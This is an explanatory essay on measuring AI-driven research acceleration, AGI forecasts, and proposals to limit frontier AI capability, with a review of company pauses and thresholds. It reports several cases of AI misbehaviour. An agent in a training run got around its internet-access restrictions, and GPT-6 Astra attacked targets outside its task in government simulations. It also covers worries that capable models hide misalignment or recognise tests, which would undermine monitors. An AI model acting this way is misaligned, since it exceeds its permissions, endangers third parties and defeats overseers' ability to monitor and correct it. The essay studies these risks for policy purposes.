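The index also measures autonomy, which Morris and colleagues deliberately kept separate from capability. Anthropic could raise the figure by supervising the same model less closely. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down. Some of the rise since February may therefore reflect changes in how staff work rather than in what Claude can do.

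Any such percentage also depends on how people count the work. If an AI system leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one ten-hour task, the system leads 91 per cent of the tasks but only half of the hours.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. It acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might credit Claude with an idea that two researchers had worked out over lunch, because nobody wrote the conversation down. If this bias were constant, it could make the 26 per cent too high without producing much of the increase. But if agents also began keeping fuller records between February and August, the bias would have grown. People could check for it by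 rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

### How a target goes wrong

When a company certifies its own success, outsiders usually see its conclusions but not the data behind them. An independent assessor can help. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably.

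METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and made few fully autonomous contributions.

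Readers can't check most of this, however. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR, though an outside assessment is still better than a company's own word. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains.

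Self-assessments can also be too low. METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In that report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR estimated something slightly different, comparing Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, when staff already had some help from AI. Still, a company has different incentives when reporting on risk than when announcing that it has hit a target.

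Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

A target can also go wrong because its definition changes. We can detect this by comparing a company's wording when it sets a target with its wording when it claims success. "Intern-level" suggests a comparison with human interns, but OpenAI's September definition contains no such comparison. That doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, since "intern-level" was too vague to set one. The wording can also change as other people repeat it. Kahn quotes OpenAI's definition without the part about tasks that take a few days, and a much weaker system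 could meet the shortened version.

Training towards the measure is harder to spot, because the score really does go up. The usual sign is that related abilities don't improve along with the score. METR warns that the index it used for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, because a program can grade millions of attempts.

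Models can also reach the top of a narrow measure quickly, even if nobody trains them for it. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A researcher needs to be able to reproduce results, but reproducing them doesn't require an original idea.

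Asking the people who use the system is no safer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast. A company that had promised to make its researchers ten times as productive could therefore declare success based on a poll when its overall progress had only about doubled.

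### How the definition moves a forecast

Forecasters face a similar problem, because the date they give depends on what has to happen by then. Four groups are useful to compare. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted events unusually well in the past. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at AI conferences. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios and builds models of AI progress.

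| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, "superhuman coder" | AI does any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, faster and more cheaply | April 2025 | March 2027, in one scenario |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game playing | July 2026 | August 2028 |
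| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotics task | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| FRI, superforecasters | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2023 | 2047 |
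| AI Impacts, "full automation of labour" | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2023 | 2116 |

The two Metaculus questions are the cleanest comparison. The first requires a system to pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a good student on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and explore an old Atari game. The second requires a tougher Turing test with images and sound, broad exam knowledge, difficult programming, and the physical assembly of a model car. In late July 2026, the two forecast dates were a little over four years apart. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and about 1,900 the second, probably with a lot of overlap, so the different definitions likely explain most of the gap.

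FRI's dates are later still, even though its definition doesn't require a robot. A likely reason is the phrase "every mainly non-physical occupation", which applies the weakest-area rule to jobs. A system would have to outperform 90 per cent of chief executives, diplomats and psychotherapists, among others, and falling short in any one occupation would disqualify it. Metaculus's tests include nothing like running an organisation.

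But FRI also asked different people, who may expect slower progress. The gap of about 15 years between its median and Metaculus's later date therefore combines the effects of the definition and the forecasters. The published figures don't separate the two, but FRI could do so by asking its own panel the Metaculus questions. FRI's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, and they would be later without that assumption.

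The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts questions is more puzzling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, attributes the later date partly to economic deployment, since a company may not use a machine as soon as it works. But the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Taken literally, the two definitions describe almost the same event, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job.

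The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. Each respondent answered only one version, and those asked about occupations had to start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Automation may seem further away when people think about a surgeon than when they think about "tasks" in general. RAND also reports that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Policymakers shouldn't conclude from this survey that society will have 69 years to adjust after machines can do everything.

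The AI Futures Project's milestones mostly concern AI research. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher, better than any human at the job, follows in September. The scenario describes one possible course of events, so its dates aren't medians. The group's later model starts with a different milestone from the superhuman coder, an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff.

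Someone could expect automated coders in 2028 and still agree with FRI's experts about 2050, because the two dates refer to different achievements. But that person would have to believe that automating AI research would not quickly lead to machines that can do everything else. The AI Futures Project expects that it would, so a shared definition of AGI would not resolve this disagreement about speed.

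### What remains when the definition is fixed

We can isolate disagreement about speed by comparing different people's answers to the same question. The median forecasts of FRI's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, but individuals within each group can disagree much more. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given different dates for the same milestones, even though they built their model together. RAND similarly finds that people with the same training and data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

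Forecasts for the same question have also changed over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts for Metaculus's general AI questions have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. Because the questions stayed the same, a change in definition can't explain these shifts. They suggest that forecasters now expect faster progress, although the people answering may also have changed.

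METR's assessment gave forecasters something more concrete to check. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR measured growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low.

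The same blogger calculates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation is uncertain. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

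A lasting change in the speed of progress would shift a forecast about as much as a change in the milestone's definition. A milestone ten years away at the old pace would be a little over five years away at 1.9 times that pace. That shift of nearly five years is slightly larger than the gap between Metaculus's two questions. But METR measured one company on one kind of task, so moving every forecast by that much would require a lot more evidence.

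RAND suggests that planners prepare for several timelines and agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. One trigger it proposes is that AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. At Anthropic in August, Claude was about halfway to that threshold if "substantially automated" means AL4, but well past it if AL3 is enough.

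## Using a level as a limit until safeguards are shown

A developer that reaches a limit has to stop, at least until it has met a stated condition, whereas a planner who sees one of RAND's triggers only has to reconsider. Many supporters of such limits call the policy "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

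A staged limit needs five parts: a measure, a first threshold on that measure, a condition for passing the threshold, someone to verify both, and a consequence for developers who pass the threshold without meeting the condition. For example, several companies might agree not to build a system that is better at breaking into computers than 90 per cent of people who do it professionally, until a government laboratory has spent a month trying and failing to steal the system. The same laboratory would test the system's abilities, and a company that broke the agreement would lose its supply of chips.

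Without a threshold, every company can support the limit and expect it to apply to somebody else's next model. If nobody verifies compliance, companies have to take one another's word, and a company that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first.

Proposals of this kind predate the current debate. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested capping how much the most advanced AI could improve each year and creating an international authority that could inspect, audit and restrict any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The plan included a way to check compliance and respond to violations, but it gave no figure for the cap or the threshold.

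### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, makes the most detailed case for a particular measure. He wants to measure models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later methods such as reinforcement learning mostly draw them out.

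A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, which must not have been in the model's training data. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another, its log-perplexity is 1.2 with natural logarithms, the same as if it had given 30 per cent, the geometric mean of the two, both times.

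The same conversion works for Pachocki's figures. The percentages below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. With base-2 logarithms, they would range from about 50 to 62 per cent.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability per token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
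| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent compounds over a long text. On the same assumption, the model at 0.76 would typically give a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

Pachocki prefers this measure partly because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Most modern tests would reveal little about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's day, but log-perplexity can be measured for both models. Developers can also measure log-perplexity repeatedly during pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed a limit.

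Pachocki is also worried about speed. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work would keep up. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. He attributes most of this to long-term research and spending on computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

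Pachocki therefore has a measure, which he would combine with others, but not quite a first threshold. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models with those abilities, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses these models. He separately asks the industry to set a first limit but doesn't give its value. A reader could reasonably infer that he has 0.70 in mind, though he doesn't commit to it.

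Pachocki's condition for going further is a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. To make the milestone testable, developers would have to specify how reliable the successor must be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 per cent of planted misconduct, for example, they would need it to catch about 300 cases in a row. The result still might not carry over to real use, because he expects more capable models to become better at recognising tests.

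The essay names no verifier and no consequence.

### What log-perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its score. The blogger thezvi shows that this is a serious problem using OpenAI's own chart, where GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, even though OpenAI's models had improved enormously since. On the same chart, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5.

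Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that a data analyst at Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A limit halfway between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, which was much more capable. A cap on computing power might have had a similar flaw, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

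This is a strong objection to using log-perplexity as the only measure, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements". Much then depends on what those are and what happens when the measures disagree. If a developer has to stop when any measure crosses its threshold, including log-perplexity can only make the limit stricter. If the developer has to stop only when all of them do, it could continue with a dangerous model because log-perplexity had not crossed its threshold.

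Comparing companies is also hard because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95. The second model predicted the file better even though its log-perplexity is higher, because its total error over the file is 190, against 200 for the first.

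Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. He suggested that companies that divide text differently might report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens.

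That would fix the problem with tokens but not the one with data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A company whose training data looked less like that code could score worse with an equally capable model, and under a limit it would benefit from the worse score. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, stay above the threshold, and teach the model to program afterwards. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between stages of training, and a developer close to the limit would have reason to blur it further.

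According to the blogger thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the chart's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. OpenAI has admitted that the amount of held-out data is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and if the chart doesn't correct for this, longer tokens could be hiding some of the progress after GPT-4. thezvi doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same scores in bits per byte, with margins of error, on several kinds of text.

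Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes a different objection. He points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. Pachocki says much the same about his own figures. So nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent. It might stop developers just before a dangerous ability appears, or well after.

The link between the score and the abilities may also be weaker than the table suggests. Discussing the breakthrough at 0.76, thezvi points out that everything about OpenAI's models tends to improve over time, so mathematical ability and log-perplexity would improve together even if they had little to do with each other. Researchers could test the link by giving base models with different scores the same later training and comparing the results.

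Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but 13 per cent if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this floor, so successive limits would probably need to be closer together.

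Despite these problems, some people who study such measures support using log-perplexity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called it a natural metric to track and to set limits on. A colleague writing as Tenobrus considered it a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. thezvi wants other companies to publish their scores even if outsiders can't compare them yet, since a sudden improvement between two models from the same company would still be informative. Watching for such improvements seems the best use of the measure for now. A fast fall in log-perplexity is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before continuing, even though nobody knows what any particular score means.

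### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the measure in a broader OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose the principles that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

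The second principle describes a staged limit of the kind Pachocki wants. The first could go further and require a developer to stop even after passing every safety test. Altman and Brockman would apply it even to perfectly aligned AI, because they think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

"Relative to people" doesn't specify which people. A system that far exceeds any one scientist may still fall short of a research institute. Altman and Brockman also say that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow", which could refer to what people can do unaided or to what they can do with AI. Unaided ability changes slowly, so a limit based on it would hardly move in the next decade and would hold developers back. A limit that counts AI assistance would not, because every new model would raise it. For example, if the limit is twice the output of the best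 engineer and a new assistant doubles that output, the limit doubles too. Developers can then build a better assistant, which raises the limit again.

The proposed measure doesn't help to choose between them. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but a log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't compare a model with people, as an IQ score would. IQ scores are scaled by convention so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

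Researchers could try to establish a human baseline by asking people to predict tokens. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did roughly that, and found that people were worse at it than even fairly small language models. If the limit were relative to human log-perplexity, the industry would have crossed it years before anyone proposed it. The result doesn't show that those models were more intelligent than people, because language models are trained to predict tokens, while people read for meaning and almost never have to put a probability on the next piece of a word.

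An indirect comparison is more promising. Researchers could give the same mathematics problems to models and professional mathematicians, and find the log-perplexity at which models usually outperform most of the professionals. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexities and would score very differently on such a test. Researchers would therefore have to use the "other evaluations" that Altman and Brockman mention to compare models with people, and treat log-perplexity as an early warning.

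Altman and Brockman describe the condition for the first threshold more clearly than the threshold itself. They want the condition to focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They don't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so their statement is less specific on these points than OpenAI's 2023 plan. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

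Altman had stated the burden of proof more plainly at the United Nations in September. He said that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This condition could apply to every new system, so it doesn't require an agreed capability scale, but someone other than the developer must decide whether the case is strong.

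### Amodei's plan for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has focused on who would enforce a limit. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Only the second step implied limits, and Amodei added detail to it on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their statement.

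*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

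Amodei's proposed law would pace AI development with a staged limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them. His plan therefore includes a verifier and a consequence but lacks a measure. Pachocki's plan supplies a measure without the other two, so the plans would fit together fairly well, except that Anthropic prefers to test capabilities directly. thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete metric of its own.

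The speed limit instead restricts how quickly developers move from one model to the next, not how capable any model may become. For 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei says that this would "function as a control rod", which in a nuclear reactor absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away.

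The comparison is apt because the same wait lengthens each development cycle proportionally more as AI research gets faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model and can't start without help from the previous one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each cycle 50 to 75 per cent longer. If automation cut building time to 10 days, the same wait would make the cycle seven to ten times as long. Even if building took no time, the company could complete about four to six cycles a year. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the older model while they waited.

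A waiting period still needs a measure of capability, because it applies only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors. Without that measure, a developer could divide a large improvement into several small ones and claim that none of them triggered the wait. The wait can also end without anything having become safer, unless the agency uses its power to extend it.

The agency would also need enough staff. In comments on another framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass an assessment is binding only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.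 According to the paper, liability for severe harm is what would give the other duties consequences. Amodei would keep existing liability even for companies that comply with the new law.

The strongest doubts are about whether companies could satisfy the rules without becoming safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks any of the large developers could game such a report if it chose to. He also thinks evaluators now inside the companies don't have the full access employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A threshold on a measurable quantity would be harder to game than a written report, which is one reason to add something like Pachocki's figures to Amodei's law.

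Other critics object to who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader does gain if everyone has to stop where they are, but this objection is about who should set the thresholds, and Amodei's later plan gives that job to an agency. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

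Some lawmakers consider any threshold that companies can eventually pass too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. A ban would still need every part of a staged limit except the condition for going further. Somebody would have to measure whether a system was superintelligent and punish a company that built one.

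| Proposal | Measure | First threshold | Condition for passing | Verifier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Log-perplexity and others | No value; new abilities expected at 0.68 to 0.70 | A milestone in monitoring | None named | None named |
| Altman and Brockman | Perplexity and other evaluations | None | Safeguards, starting with monitorability | None named | None named |
| Amodei, pacing | Capability, by tests not yet chosen | Left to an agency | Matching improvements in safety | Agency or licensed testers | No training or deployment |
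| Amodei, speed limit | A large gain in capability, not yet defined | Each much more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer | Agency | No use in building successors |

### Thresholds in practice

Companies have had their own thresholds for several years. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The April 2025 version required sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with a High ability, and also during development if the ability was Critical. The framework therefore had thresholds, a condition and a measure of sorts, and OpenAI verified its own compliance.

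On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began giving selected customers access. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

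The August pause is a good example of how a limit should work under uncertainty. OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out that the threshold had been crossed, without waiting for proof. The September release also followed the framework, which had always required safeguards at the threshold rather than a permanent stop. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient.

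Independent evidence came later in the month from the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The results show how much depends on safeguards around the model. The released version has its filters on, so the test doesn't establish that it is unsafe, but filters that stop a customer's dangerous request may do little about an attack that the model starts by itself.

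OpenAI paused again later in September because an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access, not because a model had reached a new level. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman say the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. thezvi's list of OpenAI's log-perplexity scores includes GPT-6.2 and a still better internal model, so the Critical level has not stopped the company from building more capable systems.

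Anthropic's experience shows how competition can lead a company to drop a limit before anybody tests it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if a cautious company stops while an equally capable and less careful one continues. But the new rule allows Anthropic to continue in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

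Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, though no pledge required it. It postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted to improve alignment and security for that generation first. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. That is less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei wants in law.

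The delay has a condition and a consequence, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's investor prospectus is even more guarded, and says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi). Investors seem to have taken the delay calmly, since Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A six-week delay that a company chooses for itself is a much easier test than a limit that would make it lose its lead.

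## Whether development could stop near human level

Under a staged limit, developers could make their first long stop at roughly human level, where AI systems can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Supporters of stopping there expect such systems to help with research on making more capable ones safe, while people can still follow what the systems do. Much of the economic benefit of AI would also be available by then.

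### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan centred on safety research by human-level systems. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that existing alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, and that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence in steps. To check whether they could trust this researcher, staff would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether their methods detected them.

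OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

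OpenAI never tried the plan at the promised scale, so we can't tell from the team's fate whether automated safety research would work. But the episode shows how easily safety research can lose out when it competes for chips with a company's other work. A pause would help because nobody would be using chips to train more capable models, although serving customers would still take a lot of them.

The 2023 plan treated human level as a target on the way to superintelligence and did not include a pause. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a system that can advance both deep learning and alignment. This revives part of the idea, but the system would also speed up capability research.

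Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, doubts that a chain of AI systems, each aligning the next, would preserve what people want. He compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. In the end, the company cares for ferns about as much as its executives and shareholders already did. The comparison leaves out the thorough checks OpenAI planned to run on its systems, which a fern couldn't run. OpenAI's plan therefore depends on whether those checks can detect a system that behaves well only while it needs to.

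### A pause at expert level

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had written *AI 2027*, published a more specific proposal called *AI 2040*. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

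In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that development pauses in the mid-2030s at what the group calls "top-expert-dominating AI". The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. This level is well above what "human level" suggests, because the systems can do what top experts do, faster and more cheaply, and their number doubles once or twice a year.

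Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. If each was otherwise equal to a human researcher, together they would do the work of 100 billion human researchers. To follow all of it, each person on Earth would have to keep up with the work of about a dozen full-time researchers.

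Limiting what each system can do therefore doesn't keep their combined work within what people can follow, unless developers also limit how many systems run and how fast. People might not need to follow everything, since a method that took a thousand years of AI labour to find might take only a week to explain. But they would have to trust the systems that found it. Kokotajlo warns that a capable system might realise that it is misaligned and hide this for as long as it has to. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and his group puts the chance that governments adopt anything like that plan at 5 to 20 per cent.

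The scenario's economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans are employed, and a citizens' dividend gives people an income after they lose their jobs. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how a pause at this level could leave people much richer.

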